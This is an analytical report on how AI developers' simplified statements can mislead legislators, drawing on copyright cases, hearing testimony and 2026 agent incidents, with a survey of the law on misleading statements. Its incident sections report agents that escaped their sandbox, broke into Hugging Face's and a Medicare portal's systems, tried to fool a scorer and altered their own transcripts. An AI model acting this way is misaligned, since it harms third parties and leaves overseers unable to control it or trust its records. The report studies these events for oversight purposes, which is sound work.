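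A week later the Munich Regional Court ruled for GEMA, a German society that collects royalties for songwriters, against OpenAI. According to Taylor Wessing's *Regional Court of Munich I* (2025), ChatGPT had reproduced large parts of song lyrics by nine well-known German authors in response to simple requests. OpenAI argued that its models don't store particular texts but reflect patterns learned from the whole training set. The court said it didn't need to decide how memorisation works. It found that the lyrics were too long and complex for the match to be a coincidence, so they were "reproducibly contained in the model", which was enough to make the model a copy.

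German law allows copying for text and data mining, automated analysis that looks for patterns. According to *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA's claim against OpenAI for unauthorised reproduction* (Meese, 2025), the court accepted that this covered preparing training data but not memorising whole lyrics.

The two courts disagreed less than the results suggest. Taylor Wessing considers their reasoning comparable and thinks the results differed mostly because of the evidence. GEMA showed the court lyrics the model had produced, and Getty had nothing similar. So a legislator shouldn't conclude from the London ruling that models never keep copies, or from the Munich one that they always do. Both losing sides appealed, according to Hogan Lovells' case summaries.

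The Munich court reached the same view in July 2026, in a case that GEMA brought against the music generator Suno over six well-known songs. Suno too argued that its weights contained only learned patterns, and the court again relied on the model's outputs. Some of the evidence was weaker this time because GEMA had entered the same request up to 176 times per song. Morrison Foerster expects this to be a focus of any appeal (*Munich Regional Court Finds Unlicensed AI Music Training Infringing*).

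An American case shows how much the result depends on which books are tested. In June 2025, a federal judge in California ruled for Meta in the lawsuit that Kadrey and other authors had brought. Meta had trained its models not to repeat certain texts, and even with prompts designed to get round this, the plaintiffs' expert couldn't make any of them produce more than 50 words and punctuation marks from the plaintiffs' books. Cooper and colleagues found almost nothing of Kadrey's novel in Llama 3.1 70B, but they found most of a book by another plaintiff, Ta-Nehisi Coates. This is consistent with the expert's result, because Cooper and colleagues looked for passages of only 50 tokens, and the book could be in the weights in pieces without being easy to extract.

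### Where a model is unlike a student

Students memorise things too, so memorisation alone doesn't make the comparison with a student wrong. An actor who knows all of *Hamlet*, for example, learned it by reading. The more important difference for a legislator is that a developer can copy a model's weights at almost no cost, while nobody can duplicate the actor. Anyone who downloads a model that has memorised a book also receives the book in some form. Cooper and colleagues conservatively assume that people have downloaded Llama 3.1 70B a million times. If the law treats the weights as a copy of *Harry Potter*, Meta may have distributed a million copies.

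A model also differs from a student in how it can be made to forget. Artists can ask Stability to leave their work out of future training, and Senator Padilla asked Brooks how a model could unlearn a picture it had already trained on. Brooks said the company retrains some models from scratch on new data, while others are adjusted versions of an old model and may keep its "basic knowledge". A developer willing to pay for the training can start a model again without a certain painting, which a teacher can't do with a student. A senator who thinks of the model as a student might not realise that the law could require this kind of retraining.

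Adobe's general counsel, Dana Rao, used a similar comparison at the same hearing for a different purpose. "Like the human brain, AI learns from the information you give it," he said, and he argued that governments should support access to data because more data means better answers and less bias. Adobe had trained its image generator, Firefly, only on licensed pictures, and when staff first asked it for a lawyer, it showed only white men. Rao told Padilla that a company can correct this by adding more varied data or by putting filters on top of the model. Filters have no obvious counterpart in a brain that learns by reading, and they weaken the case for giving developers access to all data. Rao acknowledged this, calling it "a tension in the system".

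### A student in training, a paintbrush in use

Brooks compared the model in training to a student in a library. He called the model in use "a creative tool, not an independent agent", like a paintbrush or a camera. Each comparison suits the company at the stage where he applied it, because a student needs no licence to look at pictures and a paintbrush maker isn't responsible for what people paint. This doesn't show that he chose them for that reason. Training does resemble learning in some ways, and in 2023 an image generator did wait for instructions. But an overseer who hears both comparisons should ask why he likened the model to a person during training and to a tool afterwards.

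The Munich court rejected the second comparison in substance. OpenAI had argued that users were responsible for the lyrics because they had typed the requests. The court answered that the requests were simple, and that OpenAI had chosen the training data and designed the model. A paintbrush, unlike the model, doesn't contain any lyrics. Cooper and colleagues would hold the developer more responsible when a simple request produces a copy, and the user more responsible when it takes hundreds of attempts.

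Some critics object to all language that describes AI in human terms. The linguist Emily Bender argues that such language, along with talk of catastrophe, makes companies' products sound more powerful than they are. Karla Ortiz, an artist who testified alongside Brooks, called artificial intelligence "a misleading term" because the systems depend entirely on work by people like her (*Written Testimony of Karla Ortiz*, 2023). Listeners who are told that a model "learns" may think about what it has achieved and forget whose pictures it used. These critics can also point to the May hearing, where Senator Durbin said he couldn't recall large companies ever coming to "plead with us to regulate them". Altman's warnings there accompanied a proposal for licences, which might burden a small competitor more than OpenAI.

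Other critics worry more about describing AI as a tool. Marcus complained that developers don't entirely understand how their systems work and can't guarantee that they are safe, a complaint that wouldn't apply to a simple tool such as a hammer. This objection has become stronger since 2023 because companies now sell agents that choose their own steps for hours at a time. An official who thinks of an agent as a tool will ask who was using it but may not ask what it did unsupervised.

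Both groups are right about some decisions. Human-like words mislead in a dispute over whether artists should be paid, because they suggest that the model is a learner with a right to look at the art, while mechanical words mislead when the question is whether an agent needs supervision. Experiments by Hou and colleagues suggest that verbs such as "think" barely change people's opinions, so the specific claims that come with an analogy, such as "training data is not stored in the model", probably deserve more of an overseer's attention than the vocabulary.

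## How did accounts of the 2026 AI agent incidents differ?

Developers' accounts of particular incidents are often easier to check than their general claims about how their models work, which can take years to check. Agents leave records, and more than one party investigates an incident. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both had to explain why their agents had acted on other people's computer systems without permission, and fuller accounts usually followed within weeks or months.

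### Why the agents attacked Hugging Face

The July attack on Hugging Face began with OpenAI testing its models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking exercises. In each one, an agent has to break into software through a particular security flaw and retrieve a secret piece of text, called a flag, to prove that it succeeded. An automatic scorer then marks the attempt. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents off the internet and apart from each other, but they got round both restrictions.

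On 21 July, a day after linking its agents to the attack, OpenAI (2026) explained that the agents had broken into Hugging Face to get the test's solutions. It called its findings preliminary but wrote that "all evidence" suggested the models were "hyperfocused on finding a solution". The press repeated this explanation. The following week, Fortune (2026) wrote that the agents had been looking for answers and might not even have considered it cheating.

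METR and Redwood reached a different conclusion in August. They found that within hours of finding each other, and days before the attack, the agents had worked out how to produce the flag for any exercise. But the agents had read the paper describing ExploitGym, and expected the scorer to check how they had obtained the flag and fail them for taking a shortcut. They spent most of their effort trying to fool this check, and attacked Hugging Face mainly for clues about how the scorer worked. Many of them acknowledged in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their task. The attack was also pointless, because OpenAI's version of the scorer checked only the flag.

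OpenAI published two documents on the same day as METR. In its technical report, OpenAI kept to the July explanation that the agents "looked to cheat by finding the solutions online". The shorter companion post, OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), includes both motives. OpenAI calls looking up solutions "a primary driver" there, but adds that most agents already had the flag and that many carried on because of what they thought the scorer would check. An overseer who read the technical report but skipped the post would have got the less accurate explanation.

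METR had AI agents label the reasons for joining that appeared in the written reasoning of 100 attackers, all of which joined during the busiest hour. It found that 97 were after the scorer or information about it and 89 were after solutions or other agents' records, so at least 86 were after both. The scorer seemed to be the main motive for about 60%, and solutions or records for about 30%. METR didn't have time to check the labels carefully, and some agents may have wanted the records for clues about the scorer. The order of events, which OpenAI confirms, is better evidence, because agents that can already produce an answer have little reason to steal it.

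The July explanation looks like an honest mistake. OpenAI had known for only a day that its agents were responsible, and stealing the answers is the obvious way to cheat on a test. The phrase "all evidence" was overconfident, but the company labeled its findings preliminary.

The August report is harder to excuse by ignorance, because OpenAI had seen METR's drafts by then and described the second motive in its own blog post. The technical report's explanation also suits the company better. It presents the attack as reward hacking, which means getting a high score in a way the test's designers didn't intend. OpenAI points out that all current leading models do this. But a company that wanted to hide the other motive would be unlikely to publish it the same day in the more readable document. Perhaps different people wrote the two documents and nobody reconciled them.

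### What a regulator would do differently

If the agents attacked to get answers, a regulator could ask the developer to keep answers off the internet and improve its security. But if METR is right, the agents broke into another company's systems because they expected a check on their conduct and were looking for a way past it. Hiding the answers wouldn't have prevented that, and a stricter scorer might have given the agents more reason to attack. This should worry a regulator whose rules consist largely of checks.

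Better security would help in both cases, and OpenAI also plans to train models not to exploit weaknesses in graders and oversight. The July explanation was therefore a faithful simplification for someone deciding whether OpenAI needed to contain its agents better, but not for someone deciding whether to rely on automatically scored safety tests.

### How many agents took part?

METR's president, Chris Painter, gave senators its counts of about 1,200 agents on the message board and 700 in the attack. But according to Liu, he also told them that OpenAI had launched about 10,000 agents, while METR's report gives the total as "tens of thousands". METR's figure covers several large batches of tests. Painter may have meant only one of them, or he may have misremembered. The share of agents that took part is much smaller if METR's published total is right.

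| Agents counted | Share that joined the attack |
|---|---|
| All agents launched, if there were 30,000 | 2% |
| All agents launched, if there were 10,000 | 7% |
| The 1,200 that used the message board | 58% |
| The 533 already active on the board when the attack began | Over 90% |

If OpenAI launched 30,000 agents, it could truthfully tell a committee that about one in fifty joined the attack, and a critic could just as truthfully say nine in ten. The low figure is relevant to how often a test goes wrong. But before allowing companies to deploy such agents in large groups, a legislator would need to know what they do once they can talk to each other, and the high figure is a better guide to that.

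### Did the agents alter the records?

The two August reports also seem to disagree about whether the agents tampered with OpenAI's records. OpenAI wrote that none of the attempts it observed "affected the logs that our graders or monitors ultimately see". METR found that agents had altered the recorded results of their own commands in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts (7%). These were small tests and easy to spot, but METR couldn't rule out subtler cases.

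Both statements could be true if OpenAI's monitors use a different record from the one METR received, or if OpenAI doesn't count harmless tests. But METR guesses that a scorer looking for cheating would have read transcripts like the ones METR had. Timing may also explain the difference. METR found the altered results on its third visit, in mid-August, and sent OpenAI a revised draft only a week before both reports came out.

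This disagreement probably matters more than the one about motive, because every later investigation will depend on the logs. When Representative Casar asked OpenAI for the logs, he presumably assumed they showed what the agents had done. OpenAI could clear up the disagreement by saying whether its monitors and METR read the same record.

### Warning signs and a "rare" event

In its July statement, OpenAI wrote that its security team had "discovered this anomalous activity internally". That was true of an alert on 19 July, but staff had noticed related activity weeks earlier. According to the August report, an internal team saw an agent using a message board and reaching the internet in late May. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, and the staff on call traced it to agents in an ExploitGym test that were using an improvised message board. They advised that the test did not need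 to stop. On 5 July, after an outage, staff found that agents had taken control of an internal system. OpenAI repaired it and restarted its hacking tests two days later.

In its summary, OpenAI wrote that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". Axios's *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) described the same report as showing that the company "missed and failed to act on" the signs. Axios's wording is closer to what happened on 27 June, when staff recognised the activity and let it continue. OpenAI added that the leaders who handled the July outage didn't know about the message board or realise its significance.

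There is good evidence that the people handling the attack itself were genuinely ignorant at first. On 17 July, the day after Hugging Face announced a break-in to its systems, OpenAI contacted the company as a customer to ask whether OpenAI's data was safe.

OpenAI also wrote that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the attack. Outsiders can't check this, and the June alert shows that an alert isn't enough if staff decide to carry on. A regulator should probably be more reassured that OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity behind a severe alert if they can't establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

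The technical report describes the incident as "a rare and unexpected confluence of events" involving impossible tasks, persistent models and messages from other agents. None of these was rare by itself. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 exercises, the company had trained the main model to be persistent, and agents had been leaving each other messages since May. The combination could still have been rare, but OpenAI's count of other incidents kept growing. On 28 July it reported "a small number of cases" in which its models had used other people's exposed passwords or keys. By October it had told more than 100 organisations about incidents involving its agents. OpenAI seems to have been honest in July, since it said its review was unfinished, but a legislator who remembered only "a small number" would have been badly out of date by October.

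### How reliable is METR's account?

METR's account is also uncertain. Its investigators had only six days on site, and OpenAI limited their review to the period from 26 June to 13 July. That excluded the message boards in May and the agents' later attack on OpenAI's own systems.

The investigators' understanding changed a lot as they got more data. The transcripts they had on their second visit covered only about 30% of the relevant activity. If OpenAI hadn't invited them back a third time, they would have published without knowing about the altered records.

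The AI agents that did most of METR's reading ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. METR found that Sol often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about. In one case, an agent had disguised a malicious change to Hugging Face's code as a harmless one, and Sol's summary didn't make the deception clear. METR warns that its report may therefore be too charitable to the agents.

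It is reasonable to worry about OpenAI's power to redact the report, but OpenAI evidently didn't remove everything awkward, since the published version conflicts with OpenAI's own account on motive and apparently on the logs.

Neither account reproduces the instructions OpenAI gave the agents. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, pointed out that OpenAI hadn't published them, and the company didn't respond when she asked about them. Casar complained about the same omission. According to METR's description, OpenAI told each agent to use only the specified flaw and warned that it would fail if it used another approach. The agents' belief in a strict scorer may therefore have come partly from OpenAI, and a regulator would need the exact wording to judge how much.

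### A hearing without OpenAI

Painter gave senators METR's account at a hearing on 30 September. Altman was absent, so nobody from OpenAI was there to dispute or add to it. Painter called the attack "just an offshoot" of a more ambitious goal and said the agents had spent days trying to conceal their cheating. Hobbhahn, of Apollo Research, told the same hearing that researchers were already seeing "scheming", in which models knowingly deceive people.

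Outside experts can also leave a misleading impression, even when each is accurate. A senator who heard both accounts could easily conclude that the July agents were hiding from humans, though METR had found little sign of that. In the cases it saw, agents that wrote about altering their transcripts were trying to fool the automatic scorer, and they rarely wrote about evading people. OpenAI had found much the same, and a company witness could have explained this briefly.

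Because Altman was absent, senators also couldn't ask OpenAI why its staff had let the test continue in June. Painter was poorly placed to answer, because METR's agreement with OpenAI excluded the company's safeguards and its response to the incident. But Altman's absence is weak evidence of concealment. A company under investigation has legal reasons not to testify, and six days later OpenAI sent its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, to answer questions in Sydney.

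### A "security vulnerability" at Medicare

Kwon went to Australia because of an incident that happened before the Hugging Face attack but took longer to come to light. On 19 June an OpenAI agent researching medical spending tried and failed to get non-public data from an Australian health agency. It then broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved data that included non-public material. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses almost 100 pages of emails and text messages, which the government tabled in parliament in November, to reconstruct what followed.

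OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August. On 10 September it emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, about a "security vulnerability", using an address for tip-offs from the public. The team explained that an OpenAI model had found a way to run commands on the server without a password, had read some internal files and settings, and had created a small test file. OpenAI had found no evidence that the model had seen patients' records. It offered to brief the agency and provide evidence.

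A careful reader would have understood from this that OpenAI's model had been inside the server. But a researcher would also use "security vulnerability" for a flaw they had found but not exploited, and the agency responded as if nobody had broken in. Its staff found the email a day and a half later and took until 15 September to confirm that the flaw existed. Meanwhile, the agency's head of cybersecurity told colleagues about "a potential vulnerability". The prime minister's office heard nine days after the email arrived. It would surely have heard sooner if the email had begun "Our agent broke into your server in June".

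OpenAI's choice of words may have been routine. Security teams often report flaws in this way, and the address existed for such reports. The company also volunteered the information, and Kwon agreed at the hearing that the breach might otherwise have gone undiscovered. This suggests that OpenAI was not determined to hide the breach, but a company that wanted to disclose it without attracting attention might have sent much the same email.

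### "Accidental" and "not super-sophisticated"

OpenAI had already apologised to Australians in a blog post when Kwon appeared before the parliamentary inquiry on 6 October. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026) reports that he told members the company's response "was not good enough" and that it should have informed those affected much sooner. He also called the breach "not super-sophisticated" and said agents could do unintended things in "an accidental way, which is what happened here".

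"Not super-sophisticated" may well be accurate, and the agency's own testers could judge that. The phrase sounds reassuring because it suggests that the agent wasn't very dangerous, but an easy break-in is worse news for the government, since weaker agents and ordinary criminals could probably have managed it too. Kwon seemed to recognise this, as he urged Australian organisations to invest more in protecting their websites. The phrase also doesn't indicate whether the agent would stop when it met a barrier.

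"Accidental" can mean that nobody at OpenAI intended the breach, and no evidence contradicts that. Listeners may also take it to mean that the breach was a fluke, but the November timeline doesn't support that reading, because the agent failed at one agency and then turned to another. The word is fair when a prosecutor wants to know what OpenAI's staff intended, but misleading when a legislator wants to know whether agents will do this again.

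The distinction could also affect who pays. At the Senate hearing, however, Hawley summarised the liability rule he favoured as "if you break it, you pay for it". Under that rule, whether the breach was accidental would make little difference.

### Waiting for the facts

Kwon said OpenAI delayed contacting the affected organisations because it "wanted to understand more of the facts". The documents show that this can explain only part of the 83 days between the breach and the email. For most of the first 54 days, OpenAI probably didn't know about the breach, which its staff found while reviewing billions of past agent runs. It had documented the incident by the end of those 54 days, so the wish for more facts could explain the other 29. A committee member with these dates could have asked what OpenAI learned in those 29 days that the agency needed to know.

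In July, OpenAI told Hugging Face about its agents on the day it found the connection and published preliminary findings the next day. However, Hugging Face had already announced the attack and was investigating, while Services Australia had noticed nothing. OpenAI may therefore disclose quickly only when someone else is about to find out. Workload could also explain the difference, because by late summer OpenAI was reviewing an enormous number of runs and had many organisations to contact, so it could have left a minor breach until later. Kwon told the committee that OpenAI had learned to inform people "even with partial information". How soon it reports the next breach will be better evidence than his explanation of the Services Australia one.

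### A true answer to a narrow question

Anthropic's head of safeguards, Dave Orr, told the same hearing that "we have not found any cases" of unauthorised interaction with Australian government systems, adding, "and we have looked." Three days later, Anthropic published a report of unintended actions its models had taken on other websites, including some run by US government agencies.

The two statements are compatible. Orr's answer was enough for an Australian official deciding whether to search government servers for traces of Anthropic's agents. But a legislator deciding whether to make every developer report incidents would need more information, because the answer could suggest that only OpenAI had the problem.

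Anthropic published the American cases within three days of Orr's testimony. Companies rarely investigate and write up incidents that quickly, so it almost certainly knew about at least some of them when he testified. But the inquiry was Australian, and Orr may have been answering the question that mattered most to it, which was whether Australian systems were affected. Anthropic may also have wanted to tell the American agencies first. Orr told the committee that Anthropic would welcome mandatory incident reporting, which would be an odd position for a company trying to hide its incidents. If a committee member had asked about unauthorised actions on anyone's systems, in any country, Orr would have found it much harder to leave out the American cases.

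OpenAI limited the scope of its own statement in a similar way on 28 July, when it announced that "no models planned for upcoming release were involved in exploiting Hugging Face." According to the August report, agents had regained administrator access to one of OpenAI's internal systems on 19 July, using a model from the same family as Astra, the company's next release. That model had different later training, and OpenAI didn't intend to release it, so the July sentence was literally true. But a regulator waiting for Astra would naturally have inferred that closely related models hadn't been involved in such incidents. If OpenAI already knew which model was responsible, its statement was a half-truth, and harder to excuse than Orr's answer because OpenAI chose the scope itself. OpenAI may well have known, since the activity on 19 July had prompted its investigation, but identifying the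 model could have taken longer than nine days.

The statement "We have not found any" is stronger evidence if the company searched thoroughly. Suppose an overseer thinks there is a 30% chance that a developer's agents have broken into a government system. If the developer's search would find 90% of such cases and it finds nothing, the chance falls to about 4%. If the search would find only 30% of them, the chance is still about 23%. The developer could truthfully give the same answer in either case, so the overseer would need to ask how it had searched to know which figure applied.

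## When does the law treat a simplified statement as misleading?

In the United States, a witness under oath can deliberately mislead a questioner without committing perjury, as long as everything the witness says is literally true. The rule comes from *Bronston v. United States* (1973). Samuel Bronston owned a film company that had dozens of foreign bank accounts. After the company ran out of money, a creditor's lawyer asked him at a 1966 bankruptcy hearing whether he had any Swiss bank accounts, and he truthfully said no. The lawyer then asked if he ever had, and Bronston replied that the company had had an account in Zurich for about six months. That was true, but he had also had a personal account in Geneva for nearly five years and had drawn more than $180,000 from it.

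A jury convicted Bronston of perjury, but the U.S. Supreme Court overturned the conviction. The statute punishes a witness for stating something "which he does not believe to be true", and Bronston believed everything he said. The Court accepted that he may have intended to mislead the lawyer, but thought the lawyer should have noticed that the answer was about the company and asked a follow-up question. It also worried that honest witnesses, who often answer slightly the wrong question under pressure, would become afraid to testify.

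This protection may not cover an answer that understates a number. The trial judge had given the jury the example of someone who enters a shop 50 times in a day and, when asked how many times, says five. The judge called that answer "technically true", since anyone who went in 50 times also went in five times. The Supreme Court doubted that it was true, because the truth of an answer depends on the question. A developer whose agents escaped 40 times could therefore lose this protection by saying "three" when a senator asks how many times it happened.

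The Court also explained why fraud law treats half-truths more strictly than perjury law does. Someone committing fraud usually chooses and arranges their own statements, whereas a lawyer largely controls what a witness talks about. By that reasoning, a developer's letter or opening statement deserves less protection than its answers to questions. Perjury law doesn't treat opening statements differently, though. And a committee member with five minutes to ask questions can't follow up as a lawyer can.

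### Without an oath, and without a word

Committees don't always put witnesses under oath, and company letters aren't sworn. A separate federal law, section 1001 of the criminal code, covers unsworn lies to the government, including those told to congressional committees carrying out an investigation or review. It forbids making false statements about a material fact, meaning one that could influence a decision, or concealing such a fact "by any trick, scheme, or device". The maximum sentence is usually five years.

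Courts have read the ban on concealment narrowly, so it may not cover a half-truth. In *United States v. Safavian* (2008), a federal official had asked his agency's ethics staff about a golf trip with a lobbyist but had not told them everything about the lobbyist's interest in the agency. An appeals court overturned his concealment convictions because no law had required him to volunteer those facts. A second jury later convicted him of making false statements. A developer that voluntarily briefs a regulator and leaves out the worst incident could make the same defence against a concealment charge.

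Securities law is stricter about half-truths than about silence. Rule 10b-5(b), the main American rule against misleading investors, forbids untrue statements of material fact and the omission of material facts needed to keep a statement from being misleading. In *Macquarie Infrastructure Corp. v. Moab Partners, L.P.* (2024), investors complained that Macquarie had not disclosed a coming shipping rule that threatened a subsidiary's fuel-storage business. The U.S. Supreme Court decided unanimously that they couldn't sue under Rule 10b-5(b) for silence alone, even if another regulation had required Macquarie to disclose the threat.

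A pure omission is silence in a situation that doesn't give it "any particular meaning" (the Supreme Court, quoted in Cleary Gottlieb's *Supreme Court Rejects Private Cause of Action for "Pure Omissions"*). A half-truth is a statement that is true "only so far as it goes, while omitting critical qualifying information" (quoted by Baker and Dikkers (2024), in *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab*). The Court illustrated the difference with a child who has eaten a whole cake. Telling his parents he had dessert is a half-truth, while saying nothing about the cake is a pure omission.

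The Court didn't say how misleading a half-truth has to be, as Kramer Levin's *Supreme Court Resolves Circuit Split* points out. This law protects investors, so a senator misled by a developer can't use it.

None of these laws mentions analogies. The nearest guidance is probably *Omnicare* (2015), a Supreme Court case about opinions in documents for investors. The Court held that a sincere opinion can still mislead if it implies something untrue about what the speaker knows or has checked. For example, "we believe we are obeying the law" suggests that the company has checked. A court could apply the same reasoning to an analogy. "Our safeguards work like a bank vault" implies that somebody has tried to break in and failed, which evidence could contradict. A vaguer comparison, such as Altman's printing press, implies so little that a court would have nothing to test.

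### What the AI laws forbid

Three newer laws deal with AI developers directly. The table gives their rules on misleading statements.

| Law | What it forbids | Maximum penalty | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | A "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk, how the developer manages it, or whether it follows its own safety framework | $1 million per violation | 1 January 2026 |
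| New York, RAISE Act | The same | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 1 January 2027 |
| EU AI Act, Article 101 | "Incorrect, incomplete or misleading" information in reply to a formal request from the European Commission | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | 2 August 2026 |
| EU AI Act, Article 99 | The same, in reply to national authorities or the bodies that certify AI products | 1% of worldwide turnover or €7.5 million, whichever is higher | 2 August 2025 |

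The two American laws cover statements to anyone, including those in interviews and blog posts as well as letters to regulators. Both exempt a statement that "was made in good faith and was reasonable under the circumstances" (quoted from AGORA's text of SB 53). The statement has to meet both conditions. The engineer who reported three deletions because she had searched for only one command acted in good faith, but a court might decide that such a careless search wasn't reasonable.

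Both laws are narrow in other ways. They define a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve help with weapons of mass destruction, an unsupervised cyberattack or serious crime, or a model evading control. Neither law would cover a false claim that a chatbot never invents legal citations, or a claim about a model trained with fewer than 10²⁶ calculations. California's rule about catastrophic risk also applies to smaller developers, but the law sets a penalty only for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Only the state attorney general can bring a case under either law.

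Legislators weakened both bills. California added the good-faith exemption and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million, according to a California State Assembly analysis. New York originally planned penalties of up to $10 million and $30 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. The earlier New York text also forbade "knowingly" making false or materially misleading statements "or omissions" in required documents (National Law Review). The New York State Senate bill that replaced it drops both terms. Prosecutors no longer have to prove that a developer knew its statement was misleading, but a developer that says nothing faces less legal risk than before.

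The EU fines are much larger. Under the European Commission's *Article 101*, a company with €20 billion in worldwide turnover could owe €600 million for a misleading reply to the Commission, whether it misled intentionally or through negligence. The rule also covers incomplete replies, which matters most for half-truths, because the Commission need only show that something it asked for was missing, not that the reply gave a false impression. But the rule applies only after an authority has made a request, so the EU, like the court in *Bronston*, relies on someone asking the right question.

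### When a developer has to speak first

All three laws also require developers to report some incidents without being asked. New York gives developers 72 hours from when they know enough to reasonably believe that a critical safety incident has happened, while California gives them 15 days from when they discover one. Both states shorten the deadline to 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The EU requires developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents "without undue delay".

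The American definitions of a critical safety incident leave out a lot. Three of the four kinds involve death, injury or catastrophic harm. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. OpenAI's agents tried to fool an automatic scorer in July, but the company could argue that cheating on one test didn't make a catastrophe more likely. Breaking into the Medicare portal probably wouldn't have counted either, since nobody was hurt and the agent wasn't deceiving OpenAI.

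A developer that learns more after filing a report "may" send an amended one, so neither state clearly requires it to correct an honest mistake in the first version. This is a strange gap, given how much OpenAI's understanding of the July attack changed within a month. The states are stricter about redactions in documents that developers must publish. A developer must generally describe what kind of material it removed and why, so readers at least know that something is missing, and it must keep the full text for five years.

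### Complaints up to December 2026

In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by releasing its GPT-5.3-Codex model without safeguards that its own framework required, according to Fortune. OpenAI said it was confident that it had complied and that the framework's wording was ambiguous. The developer writes the promise that the law then enforces, so vague wording protects the developer by reassuring readers at first and later making a violation hard to prove. No penalty under SB 53 seems to have followed.

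State attorneys general have relied more on older laws. Florida sued OpenAI and Sam Altman in June for allegedly misrepresenting ChatGPT's safety. The ten counts include fraud and breaches of the state's consumer protection law, with penalties of up to $10,000 per violation, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026).

California sued OpenAI on 16 November over the Hugging Face attack and similar incidents. The cover of the Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws rather than SB 53, possibly because the state can use them without proving that any statement was about catastrophic risk. The complaint alleges that OpenAI misled the public with assurances that it tested experimental models under strict control and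 constant oversight, when the company knew its safeguards were inadequate. It also alleges that OpenAI answered subpoenas with blog posts, public information and a few dozen redacted messages.

A complaint is one side's account, and this one contains simplifications of its own. According to the complaint, OpenAI claims it learned that it had lost control only after Hugging Face told it about the attack. Most readers would conclude that Hugging Face traced the attack to OpenAI. According to OpenAI's published account, the company found the connection itself, four days after Hugging Face announced a break-in. The complaint also says OpenAI admitted losing control of agents "over 80 times during testing", but doesn't say how many tests OpenAI ran or what counted as losing control.

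It also alleges that OpenAI "ignored or missed" warning signs. Which of the two happened could decide how much of the case survives, because OpenAI may have believed its assurances if it missed the signs, but would have known they were doubtful if it ignored them. No court has yet tried either state's claims.

### One claim in four versions

Suppose a large developer's agents have escaped from its test environment in 3 of 100,000 tests, each time through a neighbouring computer. The developer knows this and wants to reassure an overseer. The table shows the likely legal result of four things it could do, assuming the escapes are relevant to catastrophic risk.

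| What the company says | Perjury, if under oath | California or New York | EU, if the authority asked about escapes |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The model cannot act outside its test environment." | Probably | Probably a violation | Violation |
| "The test environment has no direct internet connection." | No | Probably a violation | Violation |
| "The test environment is like a sealed laboratory." | Very unlikely | Possibly a violation | Violation |
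| Nothing | No | No violation, unless an escape was reportable | Violation |

The first statement is false, because the model has already done what the company says it can't do. A witness could still argue that "cannot" meant "has no permission to", and a prosecutor would have to prove that the witness didn't believe the statement. That is difficult if the company sends a policy chief who didn't know about the escapes. Under the state laws the company itself is responsible for the statement, but it isn't clear whether a company speaks in good faith when its spokesperson believes the statement but its security team knows it is false.

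The company would also say that three escapes in 100,000 are immaterial. Neither state defines "materially". In securities law, a fact is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important, and a court could similarly ask whether a reasonable regulator would. Three escapes would matter to a regulator deciding whether to require a second barrier, since a single escape can do serious damage, even if they might not matter to someone estimating how reliable the tests are. The company couldn't blame a lack of space either, because "it has escaped in 3 of 100,000 tests" is about as short as the false version.

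The second statement is a half-truth like Bronston's, and the law treats it very differently depending on where the company makes it. A senator who hears it under oath has to notice how much it depends on the word "direct" and ask about indirect connections. The same sentence in a blog post could cost the company $1 million.

### Would stricter rules make developers say less?

These laws punish misleading statements more readily than silence, so a cautious company may decide to say less. A reader commenting on *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, an explainer on the forum LessWrong, argues that SB 53 gives companies a reason to avoid talking about catastrophic risk, because saying nothing in interviews and posts is probably safer. The Supreme Court had a similar worry about witnesses in *Bronston*.

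The worry that legal risk will discourage disclosure is most convincing for voluntary warnings. Exaggerating a danger can be as misleading as exaggerating a safeguard, so a company's lawyers might stop a researcher from publishing a frightening but uncertain result. Overseers would lose the information they most need but would still receive bland reassurance, which is harder to prove false.

One reply is that developers can't stay silent, because they have to publish safety frameworks and risk summaries and report serious incidents. The good-faith exemption also protects a researcher who states a reasonable worry and says how uncertain it is. Overseers would be better off without some of the lost statements. For example, a company might stop saying that its model "cannot" escape after its lawyers ask for evidence.

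The penalties are also small. A $1 million penalty is at most 0.2% of a large developer's annual revenue. That seems too little to make a company stay silent, but it may also be too little to deter a profitable half-truth. Small fines worked well in Boudreau and McCubbins's experiment, but the experts there couldn't stay silent because they had to recommend an answer.

OpenAI and Anthropic both published many embarrassing incidents in 2026, while SB 53 was in force. This is evidence against a severe chilling effect on disclosure, but the companies may have expected the incidents to come out anyway, and nobody knows how many warnings their lawyers removed.

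A legislature could discourage half-truths without rewarding silence by penalising incomplete answers to official questions, as the EU does. Companies would then have less reason to leave out unfavourable facts, but they might protect themselves by sending everything they have, such as 50,000 pages of logs in response to a simple question.

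## How can a non-expert test a developer's simplification?

Penalties for misleading statements come afterwards, if at all, so an overseer also needs questions to ask before making a decision. An overseer can use the seven questions below without technical training, though some require documents or people the overseer may not have. Researchers have tried only the sixth directly on non-experts. The others rest on reasoning, which experiments partly support in some cases.

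| | Question | What supports it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Where does the comparison break down? | Reasoning |
| 2 | What does it predict about a case on record? | Reasoning, using a method researchers use to score explanations |
| 3 | Do all the omissions favour the speaker? | Reasoning, plus experiments on how speakers withhold bad news |
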